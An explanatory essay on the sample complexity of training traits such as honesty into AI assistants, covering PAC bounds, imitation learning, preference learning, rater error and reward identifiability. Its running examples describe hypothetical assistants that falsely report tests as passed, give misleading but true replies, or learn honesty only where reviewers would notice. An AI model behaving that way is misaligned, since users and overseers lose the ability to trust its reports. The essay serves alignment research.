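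The disposition can also need more examples than the rule. If the disposition's prior probability were 2^−1000, the bound would be about 70,000 examples, while a familiar rule with a probability of 2^−5 would need about 650. The comparison therefore depends on each one's prior probability, not on whether it is a rule or a disposition. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that an equal prior for all candidates gives the original formula. A prior that rules out some candidates has the same effect as a smaller class.

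Langford also connects the prior to description length. If a language fixed in advance can describe h in b bits, h can have a prior probability of 2^−b, and each additional bit requires the same 69 extra examples at 1% error. Even if John McDowell is right that no code captures kindness, such a disposition may have a short description in terms of concepts the learner already has, and the number of examples needed depends on the length of that description.

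Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the same idea to explain how neural networks with far more parameters than examples can generalise. Wilson recommends using a very flexible class of hypotheses with a soft preference for simple ones, rather than forbidding complicated ones. In a curve-fitting demonstration, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows for the higher-order terms did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, for simple and complicated data and for small and large samples. Bounds of this type have given informative guarantees about how well language models with billions of parameters predict text, but they don't establish a prior probability for honesty. The figure of 2^−10 is only an illustration, although experiments suggest that pretrained models favour some dispositions from the start.

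Langford stresses that the Occam bound requires choosing the prior before seeing the training examples. It gives no guarantee to a developer who sees good results and then decides that the trait was likely all along. Even a prior chosen in advance can favour the wrong candidate. If honesty and "honesty where a reviewer would notice" both fit every example, the learner will choose whichever the prior makes more probable, and the bound will hold for either.

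### What a rule in words costs

The developer can also tell the model the rule. If that statement leaves only one candidate and it is correct, the model needs no examples, as Hanneke notes for classes with a single member. According to *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023), the philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks only a sadistic parent would teach a child a rule through reward and punishment when the parent could simply state it.

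The wording of a rule rarely leaves only one possible reading, though. "Never claim to have run a program that did not run" is unclear when the assistant has run half of a program, run a program that crashed, run an earlier version, read someone else's output, or written "this prints 4" after working out the answer by hand. If each of these five cases can go either way, the rule has 32 readings. If all 32 are equally likely, then by the formula it takes about 650 random examples to settle on the right one.

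A learner needs far fewer examples if they are chosen rather than drawn at random. Five well-chosen examples, one for each doubtful case, would be enough. Valiant's framework already allowed for this by giving the learner an "oracle" that it can ask about particular cases, as well as a supply of random ones. For a conjunction, about 20 questions to an oracle can replace 2,500 random examples. The learner starts from one situation in which the rule applies, changes one feature at a time, and asks whether the rule still applies. Whenever the answer changes, that feature is one of the conditions. If the oracle sometimes made mistakes, the learner would have to repeat its questions, but it would still need far fewer questions than random examples.

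May objects that Nichols relies too much on explicit instruction. Parents forbid lying but rarely go through the exceptions, and children later learn that most white lies go unpunished and do little harm. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, agree that people seldom spell out the full scope of a rule, except in law. Young children mostly hear "no!" or "don't!". So a rule can be stated without examples, but learners still need examples to work out its scope. These should be cases where two reasonable readings of the rule lead to different verdicts.

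### Narrow examples favour the narrow reading

Nichols's account of how people work out a rule's scope relies on the *size principle*, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, extended it to moral learning. May explains the principle with dice. A friend picks one of several dice with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times without showing you which, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die gives each particular sequence a probability of (1/6)^12 and a ten-sided die only (1/10)^12, so the results favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by about 460 to 1.

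Trait examples work the same way if the learner assumes they are random draws from everything the trait covers. Suppose an assistant is considering two hypotheses: that it should be honest in all of 100 equally common kinds of conversation, or only in the 20 kinds that concern software. Every example the developer supplies is about software. Each one has a probability of 1/20 under the narrow hypothesis and 1/100 under the wide one, so it favours the narrow one by 5 to 1. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, after four examples the odds are 5^4, or 625 to 1, in favour of the narrow one, which gives it a probability of 99.8%.

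A strong prior delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. If the learner started out favouring general honesty by 1,000 to 1, four software examples would reduce the odds to 1.6 to 1, and a fifth would make the narrow reading the favourite by about 3 to 1. More software examples would make the problem worse, but one conversation about medicine in which honesty was required would rule out the narrow hypothesis. The size principle wouldn't favour the narrow hypothesis if the learner assumed that the developer just used whatever conversations were available, because a run of software examples would then be equally likely under either hypothesis.

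People show the effect, though less strongly than the calculation suggests. Partington and colleagues told 480 adults about an imaginary island, showed them four members of one group there breaking an unstated rule about what they wore, and asked who else was breaking it. The adults applied the rule to that group alone in 54% of scorable trials when the group made up 20% of the island, 43% when it made up 80%, and 19% when no other group lived there.

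The adults were far less certain than an unbiased learner following the size principle, who would put the odds of the narrower rule at 625 to 1 after four examples from a group of 20%. The researchers infer a possible bias towards rules that apply to everyone. In a second study, with 120 children, those aged seven and eight also responded to the group's size, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size. Human learners therefore seem to prefer wide rules, which partly makes up for narrow evidence, but an AI system may not share that preference.

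Nichols uses the size principle mainly to explain why people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Adults mostly correct children for things the children did, and these are a small part of all the ways a bad outcome can come about. A child who reasons by the size principle will conclude that the rule covers only actions. In experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people who had learned a rule from examples of someone causing an outcome applied it to other actions, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome.

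If every example in a data set for honesty corrects a false statement, a model would naturally learn a rule against false statements, which permits misleading omissions. The gap could be worse for care. May observes that people wrong each other largely through omissions, such as unpaid debts, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays, so a data set without examples of omissions would leave out much of what care requires.

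A few well-chosen lessons can change how broadly a learner expects later rules to apply. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* reports experiments in which people who had first learned three rules covering both causing an outcome and allowing it came to expect the same of a new rule.

### Learning from several people's judgements

All these calculations assume that each situation has one correct verdict. Developers usually collect verdicts from many people, who may disagree because they hold different values rather than because someone made a mistake. Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, describe a framework in which the system asks several stakeholders to judge individual examples and combines their judgements into a general policy. They show how to apply classical PAC results to this problem, and that in some settings analysing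 it directly gives better results.

Combining people's judgements can average out noise, but it can also produce a more complex rule than any one person follows. Suppose three people each use a single condition to decide when the assistant should mention a flaw. The first wants it mentioned whenever money is at stake, the second whenever the user asked, and the third whenever the user is about to act. The majority then wants the flaw mentioned when at least two of the three conditions hold, which no conjunction can express. A learner restricted to conjunctions would treat part of the group's considered policy as noise.

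The learner could instead consider every policy that is the majority verdict of three conjunctions. There are at most 3^60 of these, so the clean-label bound rises from 2,500 to about 6,900 situations, each of which all three people must judge. Collecting that many judgements is feasible, but the mathematics doesn't justify following the majority. The developer has to choose how to combine the judgements before it can define "error", just as it had to choose the weights for different failures.

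### What the bounds assume

Having enough examples doesn't help if the learner can't find a hypothesis that fits them. Valiant gives ciphers as evidence that this can happen. A cipher with a 128-bit key has only 2^128 candidates, so by the counting formula about 9,200 examples are enough in principle to learn one bit of its output with at most 1% error. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can learn that bit from the examples. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) is mainly about this separate problem of which functions an efficient algorithm can learn. For complicated concepts, Valiant suggested that a teacher build them up from simpler ones that the learner can manage.

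The examples must also be independent. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the tutorial's model, but it's fairly easy to see where it fails in character training. A language model that writes 5,000 conversations from a list of 100 topics may produce 50 variations on each. In the extreme case, where the variations on a topic are near-copies, the developer effectively has 100 independent examples rather than 5,000.

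The most important assumption behind the bounds is that the situations in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. If the distribution changes but no kind of situation is more than r times as common in use as in training, the error in use is at most r times the error in training. Suppose requests to cover up a mistake make up 1 in 1,000 training conversations and 1 in 10 conversations at some company. An assistant that fails all of these requests and no others has an error of 0.1% in training, well within a 1% target, but 10% at the company. To guarantee an error of at most 1% when r is 100, the developer would have to train to an error of 0.01%, which takes 100 times as many examples, or about 250,000 for the conjunction. If a kind of situation never occurs in training, r is infinite and no number of examples is enough.

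### Guarantees without a fixed distribution

Some alignment researchers have turned to *online learning* for guarantees that still hold when the distribution changes. The learner sees one situation at a time, gives a verdict and then finds out the correct one, with no separate training period. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes, whatever order the situations come in, even if an adversary chooses them to cause mistakes.

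The simplest method takes a vote in which each remaining hypothesis has a weight equal to its prior probability. The learner follows the majority, then removes every hypothesis that was wrong. When the learner makes a mistake, hypotheses with at least half the remaining weight were wrong, so removing them at least halves the total. The total starts at 1 and can't fall below P(h), the weight of the correct hypothesis, which is never removed. The learner can therefore make at most log₂(1/P(h)) mistakes. That is ten for the disposition with a prior of 2^−10, 31 for a conjunction if all conjunctions have the same prior, and no more than 400 for a weighing. These limits hold no matter how long the assistant is in use or how strange its situations become.

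The limit is weaker when verdicts are noisy. Over T decisions, standard methods can keep the expected number of extra mistakes, compared with the best hypothesis in the class, below √(T ln|H|/2). For weighings and a million decisions, this is about 12,000 extra mistakes, or 1.2% of decisions. Ben-David and colleagues show that when verdicts are consistent but no hypothesis fits them, the extra mistakes can be kept within a constant multiple of the diameter K, but this bound again helps only if K is small.

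Online guarantees limit how many mistakes the learner makes, but not when it makes them or how much harm they do. An assistant guaranteed to make at most ten mistakes might make nine trivial ones in its first week and the tenth years later, in an irreversible decision. The method also needs someone to supply the correct verdict after each decision. If an assistant deceives a user and no one finds out, the hypothesis that led to the deception keeps its weight.

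## Choosing between demonstrations and feedback

So far, each example has been a single verdict. But an assistant writes whole replies and often works through long tasks, and the data a developer can buy to train it are mostly demonstrations of good replies and comparisons between replies. The number of examples needed to teach a trait depends a good deal on which kind the developer buys.

### Copying an expert over a long task

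*Behaviour cloning* trains a model to predict what an expert did in each demonstrated situation. Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations is behaviour cloning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Cloning has a weakness that doesn't arise with single verdicts. The model's actions affect which situations it meets next, so those situations no longer come from the same source as the training examples. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly mistakes can accumulate as a result. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the expert would reach. After one error it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it errs at every later step. An error at the first of T steps then leads to T mistakes, an error at the second to T − 1, and so on, for an expected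 total of about εT²/2. The paper's general bound is εT². In a 100-step task with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the model would average 0.1 mistakes per task if errors didn't compound, but about 5 if they did.

Suppose an assistant is halfway through a coding task and reports that the tests passed, though it hasn't run them. It was trained on demonstrations written by an honest engineer, so none of them contains a false report or shows how to retract one. The assistant may well carry on as if the tests had passed, because every such report in the demonstrations was true.

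*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer trains the model on the expert's demonstrations, lets the model act, and asks the expert what to do in each situation the model reached. The developer then adds these answers to the data, retrains the model on all of it, and repeats. In the coding example, the expert would read the false report and write the next step: "I said the tests passed, but I haven't run them yet."

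With DAgger, the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If taking back a false report takes two steps, u is 2, and the extra cost is 0.2 instead of 5 for the same task length and error rate. But if the user has already released the software because of the report, u could be as large as T, and then DAgger is not guaranteed to improve on cloning. DAgger also needs the expert to stay available for a number of training rounds that grows with uT.

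Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened the case against plain cloning. The older analysis assumed that training minimises the number of steps on which the model and the expert differ. Language models instead minimise the *log loss*, which adds up ln(1/p) over all steps, where p is the probability the model gave to the expert's actual choice. If a developer clones n complete demonstrations this way, then with probability 1 − δ the model falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

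8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the most reward a whole task can earn and |Π| is the number of candidate ways of acting. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn one point, R equals the length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

The proof bounds error over whole tasks instead of single steps. Minimising the log loss limits the chance that the model departs from the expert at any point in a task, and a departure can lower the total reward by at most R. The model and the expert act identically until the first departure, so this chance is the same on the expert's runs as on the model's.

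The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model uses the same parameters at every step (as language models do), and that some candidate matches the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, no method of correction can do better for every class of candidates. Character training usually breaks at least one of these conditions. Human writers phrase the same reply differently each time, and with a variable expert the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with the square of the length. A penalty for length can also return if no candidate matches the expert. In the experiments, task length had little effect on the shortfall in a walking simulation and an Atari game, but the shortfall grew with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complicated expert.

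Foster and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which corrections help for a different reason. The expert's first step is random and very complicated, but any mistake there is easy to repair at the second step. A learner that only copies the expert has to master the first step, while one that receives corrections can get it wrong and learn the repair within a few attempts. Corrections are therefore most worth collecting when demonstrators have habits the assistant can't fully copy.

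### When many answers are right

The assistant often doesn't need to copy the demonstrator's habits. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many correct answers, any one of which will do. It distinguishes the standard of correctness, which determines the acceptable replies to each question, from the demonstrator's habits, which determine how often that person gives each acceptable reply.

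If 1,000 questions have ten honest answers each, a demonstrator with one favourite answer per question has one of 10^1000 possible sets of habits, while the developer may be considering only 1,000 standards. The number of examples needed grows with the natural logarithm of the number of possibilities. That logarithm is about 2,300 for the habits and 7 for the standards.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't take advantage of this. It looks for the model that makes the demonstrations most probable, which is called maximising *likelihood* and is equivalent to minimising log loss. This works well when the demonstrator comes from a small class, but Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail when only the class of standards is small.

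Suppose replies about a flawed business plan could be judged by either of two standards. The strict standard accepts only replies that mention the flaw, and the lax one accepts replies whether or not they mention it. The strict standard is correct, so every demonstration mentions the flaw, but the lax standard fits all the demonstrations too. A learner that can adopt a separate habit for each question maximises likelihood by mentioning the flaw in every plan from its training data, and it can leave out the flaws in new plans without lowering that likelihood. More demonstrations don't help if most of the plans it sees after training are new. A real network might still mention the flaws in new plans, but it would do so because it tends to treat similar questions alike, not because the training objective requires it.

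Restricting the learner to one set of habits per standard can also go wrong. Suppose the learner assumes that demonstrators choose at random among all acceptable replies. For some question, the true standard accepts 101 honest replies in many formats, and a rival standard accepts 100 numbered lists, only one of which is honest. The demonstrator always gives that one honest list. Each demonstration favors the rival, because its probability is 1/100 under the rival and 1/101 under the true standard. The learner ends up writing numbered lists that are dishonest 99% of the time. The size principle misleads the learner here because the demonstrator doesn't choose at random. A developer can reduce the danger by having several people write differently worded honest answers to the same questions.

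Joshi and colleagues describe a learner that avoids both failures. It starts by giving every candidate standard a weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the standards that each possible reply meets, and gives the reply with the highest total. It then sees one correct reply from the demonstrator, but isn't told whether its own reply was acceptable. If the demonstrator's reply fails a standard, that standard's weight drops to zero. If the demonstrator's reply meets a standard but the learner's doesn't, that standard's weight doubles. All other weights stay the same.

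For example, suppose an assistant has run 40 of 50 tests, all 40 passed, and the user asks whether the tests passed. It can choose among three replies:

- "All the tests I ran passed."
- "Forty of the fifty passed, and ten haven't run."
- "I can't say yet, because ten haven't run."

"All the tests I ran passed" is true but misleading, and the other two replies are honest. The assistant is considering four standards:

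| Candidate standard | Replies it accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves no false impression | "Forty of the fifty…", "I can't say yet…" | 1 | 2 |
| Contains no false statement | All three | 1 | 1 |
| Sounds reassuring | "All the tests I ran passed" | 1 | 0 |
| Has at most six words | "All the tests I ran passed" | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four standards accept the misleading reply, so the assistant gives it. The demonstrator then answers, "I can't say yet, because ten haven't run", and the weights change as shown. The next time this comes up, each honest reply has a total weight of 3 and the misleading one has 1. The assistant might now say "Forty of the fifty passed, and ten haven't run", which is also correct, though the demonstrator never said it.

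The doubling limits the number of mistakes. Because the learner always picks the reply with the most weight, the standards whose weights drop to zero had at least as much weight as the ones whose weights double, so the total never rises. The true standard accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a real mistake. After M mistakes, its weight is 2^M. This can't exceed the starting total, which is the number of standards, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number. With 1,000 standards, the learner makes at most nine mistakes. A learner that removed the rejected standards and followed a simple majority, without doubling, could make hundreds.

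If the questions are drawn at random and the learner makes nine mistakes over 1,000 demonstrations, a version of it saved at a random point in training has an expected error below 1%. The published bound requires about 15,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence that the error is at most 1%, mainly because its constants are large. If the demonstrators are sometimes wrong, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate.

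Joshi and colleagues don't have a practical version of their learner for language models. The learner needs a weight for every candidate standard, and if the standards are neural networks, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The learner also doesn't have to identify the true standard, and demonstrations alone may not be enough to identify it.

### How much a comparison teaches

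Comparisons also give the learner examples of replies that fall short. If a rater prefers a reply that mentions the plan's flaw to one that leaves it out, the learner gets direct evidence against the lax standard. Good demonstrations would not supply that evidence, however many there were.

Preference models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952, to turn the difference between two replies' scores, Δ, into the probability that raters prefer the first reply, 1/(1 + e^−Δ). Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change the probabilities. A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the replies have similar scores. If reply A scores 0.2 higher than reply B, raters prefer A only 55% of the time.

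Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, calculated how fast a learner can recover the scores. They assume that a score is a weighted sum of d known features of the reply, such as whether it admits a mistake or cites a source. After n comparisons, with probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times

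√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed. The number needed also grows quickly if some replies are far better than others, because nearly all raters then agree and their labels give little information about the size of the gap.

This bound measures error only in the ways that the compared replies differed. If hardly any of them contained invented sources, the estimated weight for invented sources is mostly due to chance, and an assistant trained to maximise the score may start inventing them everywhere. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible actions in which a learner that picks the highest estimated score has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it gets. A more cautious learner judges each way of acting by the lowest score still plausible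 given the data, and its shortfall in the same example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Developers get some of this protection by penalising the assistant during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Raters can also rank several replies. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons and takes less work than making those comparisons separately. With enough data, fitting a model to whole rankings gives more precise estimates than treating the pairs as unrelated.

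### Learning a score first or training the assistant directly

In *reward-first* training, a developer fits a preference model to the collected comparisons, then uses its scores for reinforcement learning. The main alternative, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), has no separate scorer. It adjusts the assistant to make preferred replies more probable, and rejected ones less probable, than they were under the original model. Maiya and colleagues used DPO on pairs of responses for their persona training.

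With unlimited comparisons and sufficiently capable models, reward-first training and direct training produce the same behaviour. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when a model isn't capable enough, in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Reward-first training does at least as well as direct training if the scorer can represent the true score but the assistant can't represent the ideal behaviour. The reverse holds if only the assistant is capable enough. If both fall short, either method can do better. Direct training might be better for teaching an assistant to be honest about its beliefs, because a separate scorer has no access to them.

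Fitting a scorer first could save comparisons when data is limited, even though the extra step can lose information and can't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025) points to tasks in which checking a reply is easier than writing one. Shi and colleagues describe one way fitting a scorer could help. A scorer only has to judge finished replies, but an assistant has to choose each token according to how well the rest of the reply is likely to turn out. That depends on how the original model writes as well as on the standard, so even a simple standard can be complicated for the assistant to learn.

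If only 10 of 1,000 features affect the score, then, ignoring constants, the error of the best reward-first method after n comparisons falls as 10 × ln(1,000)/n, or about 69/n, while the error of direct training is at least 1,000/n. The reward-first method would therefore need roughly 14 times fewer comparisons to reach the same error.

But the theorem behind these figures is narrow. It covers only two-token replies, and its limit on direct training applies only when n is at least around the square of the number of features, or a million comparisons here. The 69/n rate also depends on searching through combinations of features, which quickly becomes infeasible. For a method that developers could run, the guaranteed error is √(69/n), or about 0.008 with a million comparisons, which is worse than the 0.001 for direct training. The theorem therefore gives a reason why reward-first training might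 need less data, but it doesn't prove that a practical method would.

The experiments are more encouraging, though small. Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, and using a separate scorer worked better than direct training as the data became scarcer. Collecting fresh comparisons on the assistant's own replies doesn't always let direct training catch up. It did little to improve direct training when Swamy and colleagues tried it with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

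### Rater errors that more data doesn't fix

Suppose each rater picks the better of two replies 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of 25 raters will then be right about 98% of the time. Independent mistakes like these are called *random error*, and a developer can average them out by paying for more ratings.

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the worse reply because it sounds more confident. A majority of 25 will be wrong about 98% of the time. With *systematic error* like this, more ratings only make the developer surer of the wrong answer. The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' work who preferred responses with broken web links seem to have made this kind of error. Zhu and colleagues assume that labels differ from the true score only by chance, so their bounds don't allow for systematic error. If raters consistently favour confident replies, the estimated score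 will reward confidence.

Some errors fall in between. For example, one rater may dislike long replies while another dislikes blunt ones. Labels from many different people will help, as long as those people don't all have the same biases, but more labels from the same two raters won't.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, attempts to calculate the cost of raters who mislead in only a fraction α of conversations. Gaikwad imagines two possible worlds that differ only in which replies are better in those difficult conversations. There, raters' choices depart from 50–50 by an amount ε, and everywhere else they are coin tosses. After n labels, according to the paper, a learner's expected shortfall is at least

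(γ/4) e^(−nακ)

where γ is the cost of acting as if in the wrong world, and κ is about 8ε² when ε is small.

This formula fits weak but honest labels rather than misleading raters, because the limit shrinks towards zero as n grows. The paper's own definition of the labels leads to a different result, since raters choose the better reply with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. If ε is 0.1, then in the first world reply A is better and raters choose it 60% of the time. In the second, reply B is better and raters choose it 40% of the time, so they still choose A 60% of the time. The labels look the same in both worlds, so no number of them could show which reply is better.

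Gaikwad also considers an indicator that flags the difficult conversations, which could save a lot of money if the labels are merely weak. Suppose 5% of conversations are difficult, ε is 0.1, and the developer wants to reduce the shortfall to 1% of γ. The developer then needs about 230 labels on difficult conversations, according to the paper's formula. Finding that many still means going through about 4,600 conversations, but with the indicator the developer pays raters for only 230 of them, a twentyfold saving. If the indicator catches only half of the difficult conversations, the number to go through doubles. These figures are theoretical, as the paper's plots are still placeholders.

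If raters mislead on the flagged conversations, buying more of their labels there won't help. The developer can still use the indicator to decide where to pay for better evidence, such as a doctor's opinion or a log of which programs ran. Gaikwad suggests training an indicator on a small set of audited conversations. The developer could start by having experts recheck 500 random comparisons. If raters mislead in 5% of conversations, about 25 of the 500 comparisons should come from those conversations, which may be enough to notice what they have in common.

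### Matching the data to the trait

To train honesty, a developer might begin with demonstrations from several writers, then add corrections for long tasks, where an early false report can affect everything that follows. Comparisons suit questions of tact, such as how bluntly to discuss a plan's flaws, because raters can see what they are judging. They teach factual honesty poorly when raters can't check the facts. They are also limited for teaching care, because raters usually don't know enough about the user's life, so some of the budget for comparisons should go to experts who do.

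| Kind of data | What it costs | What it teaches cheaply | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A skilled writer's time, or careful editing of replies that a model wrote | The general form of a good reply | The assistant copies the writers' habits instead of their standard, and has no examples of recovering from a mistake | New replies have the right style but mislead, and in long tasks errors cluster after the first mistake |
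| Corrections of the assistant's own conduct | An expert's time over repeated rounds of training | Recovery from mistakes, such as taking back a false report | Some mistakes are irreversible, and the expert overlooks others | Users or logs reveal mistakes that the expert passed |
| Comparisons | Little per label, but halving the error takes four times as many | Qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact | Scores are unreliable for unfamiliar kinds of reply, and the assistant learns any bias the raters share | Scores keep rising while experts' opinion of the replies falls |
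| Expert checks on flagged conversations | A high price per check, plus the audit needed to build the indicator | What is right where ordinary raters mislead | The indicator misses some kinds of conversation | Random checks of unflagged conversations find the same errors |

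## Checking whether the data can reveal the motive

A developer can collect every kind of data described above, see an honest reply every time, and still not know whether the assistant aims to tell the truth or to satisfy its reviewers. Researchers study this kind of problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a *reward function* from behavior. A reward function gives each action or outcome a number for how good it is, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and produces behavior that scores well. The same mathematics applies whether an assistant is inferring its demonstrators' aims or a developer is inferring the assistant's.

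Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000 and already recognised that many reward functions can fit the same conduct, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A constant function, which gives every outcome the same number, fits any conduct. If no outcome is better than another, no choice can be a mistake, so an honest engineer, a swindler and a person typing at random all act optimally. Further observations can never rule this function out, so a learner needs some other reason to reject it.

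### Which reward functions the data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a test that a developer can apply before collecting any data. The test assumes unlimited data of one kind, such as demonstrations, and groups together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. Every reward function belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a *partition*. Even a perfect learner can only identify the group that contains the right reward function, and can't tell which function in that group it is.

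The developer then groups the reward functions again, this time by the answer the developer wants from them. If the purpose is to find the best conduct, two functions belong together when they have the same best conduct. The data are sufficient if every group from the first grouping lies entirely inside one group from the second. If f(R) is the data that reward function R would produce and g(R) is the answer the developer wants, this condition means that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

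Better processing can't help if the data can't reveal the motive. For example, if two motives would lead to the same comparisons, no preference model can distinguish between them.

Suppose a coding assistant has not run a program's tests. It can admit this, which ends the task, or it can run the tests and then report the results accurately. Under reward function A, the admission earns 3 points, running the tests earns nothing and the accurate report earns 10. Later rewards usually count for less, in this case 10% less per step, so running the tests and reporting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 points at the start. This is more than the 3 points for the admission, so the best choice is to run the tests.

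*Potential shaping* turns A into a different function with the same best conduct. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for finished tasks. It then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. Suppose the state in which the assistant knows the test results has a potential of 5, and every other state has a potential of 0. Under the new function, B, getting the results earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, reporting them earns 10 − 5 = 5, and the admission still earns 3. Running the tests and reporting is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 points, the same as before. The bonus for entering a state always cancels against the deduction for leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it changes the value of every option by the same amount.

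An assistant with function A cares only about what it tells the user, while one with function B also values knowing the results. As Skalse and colleagues note, Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which conduct is best, in any environment. A developer can therefore ignore the difference between A and B unless they want to describe the assistant's motives as well as get good conduct from it.

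How much the data reveal about the motive depends on the kind of data. *Optimal conduct* shows only that running the tests is better than the admission, and it would look the same whether the report earned 4 points or 4,000.

*Noisily rational conduct* means choosing better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the standard model, an option worth Δ more than another is e^(βΔ) times as likely to be chosen, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If β is 0.5, the 6-point advantage of running the tests gives odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. A learner that knows β can work backwards from the odds to the advantage, so a slightly careless demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one. But the advantage is 6 points under both A and B, so the learner still can't tell them apart.

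Raters can also compare *trajectories*, which are step-by-step records of what happened. Whole tasks that start in the same state have values of 9 and 3 under both functions, so comparing them can't distinguish A from B. Comparing single steps can. Under A, the admission scores 3 and running the tests scores 0. Under B, the admission still scores 3, but running the tests scores 4.5. But raters would have to judge running the tests without giving it credit for the report it makes possible, which is hard for people to do.

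| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data settle in the example | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal conduct | Running the tests is better | By how much, and whether the function is A or B |
| Noisily rational conduct, with β known | Running the tests is better by 6 points | Whether the function is A or B |
| Noisy comparisons of whole tasks | Running the tests is better by 6 points | Whether the function is A or B |
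| Noisy comparisons of single steps | Whether the function is A or B | Rewards for events that never happen |

### Values and flaws in reasoning

The calculations above assume a known link between what people value and what they do. In practice, the same action can come from different values. Someone who tells a friend that a weak business plan is brilliant may value honesty but lose their nerve, or may care more about the friend's mood and act on that. An assistant that learns from this person should learn honesty in the first case and flattery in the second.

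In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked whether a learner could infer both a person's values and their way of reasoning by preferring the simplest combined explanation of their behavior. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such a learner always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the behavior but are useless for explaining what the person wants.

Any complete account has to reproduce the person's conduct, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that conduct. Adding one line to that description, "this person reasons perfectly and values doing exactly this", gives an account that is almost as simple as any could be. So does adding "this person values nothing and does this out of habit". A sensible account has to describe both the person's values and their lapses of nerve, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose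 it. With a few more words, the sensible account can even be reversed, so that the person hates honesty but always picks the option they like least.

This is consistent with the Occam bound, which is about predicting verdicts, because all these accounts predict the same conduct. They differ in what they imply about how to help the person. An assistant that adopted the perfect-reasoner account would reproduce every lapse as though the person had intended it.

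Researchers have mostly responded by adding assumptions about people. Among the work that Skalse and Abate review, Evans and colleagues (2016) allowed for people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and Singh and colleagues (2018) for different attitudes to risk. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of human reasoning from data in a separate step, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from psychology and found that wrong models can lead to large errors about what a person values, but the errors shrink as the models become more accurate.

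These replies seem partly right, since people successfully read each other's motives every day using such assumptions. But the assumptions have to come from something other than the conduct in question. A psychologist can learn about impatience from experiments with known sums of money, but no comparable experiment determines whether a white lie is a lapse or an expression of kindness, because that is partly an ethical judgement. The developer could treat the person's later regret as evidence of a lapse, but this is also an assumption.

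No model of human behavior is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate studied how wrong a model can be before it leads to false conclusions. For each standard model, they derived conditions that specify exactly which differences between real and assumed behavior are tolerable.

Some errors are harmless. If a learner assumes that β is 1 when it is really 0.5, it will estimate that running the tests is better by 3 points instead of 6. It will halve every other advantage too, so its ranking of the options will still be correct.

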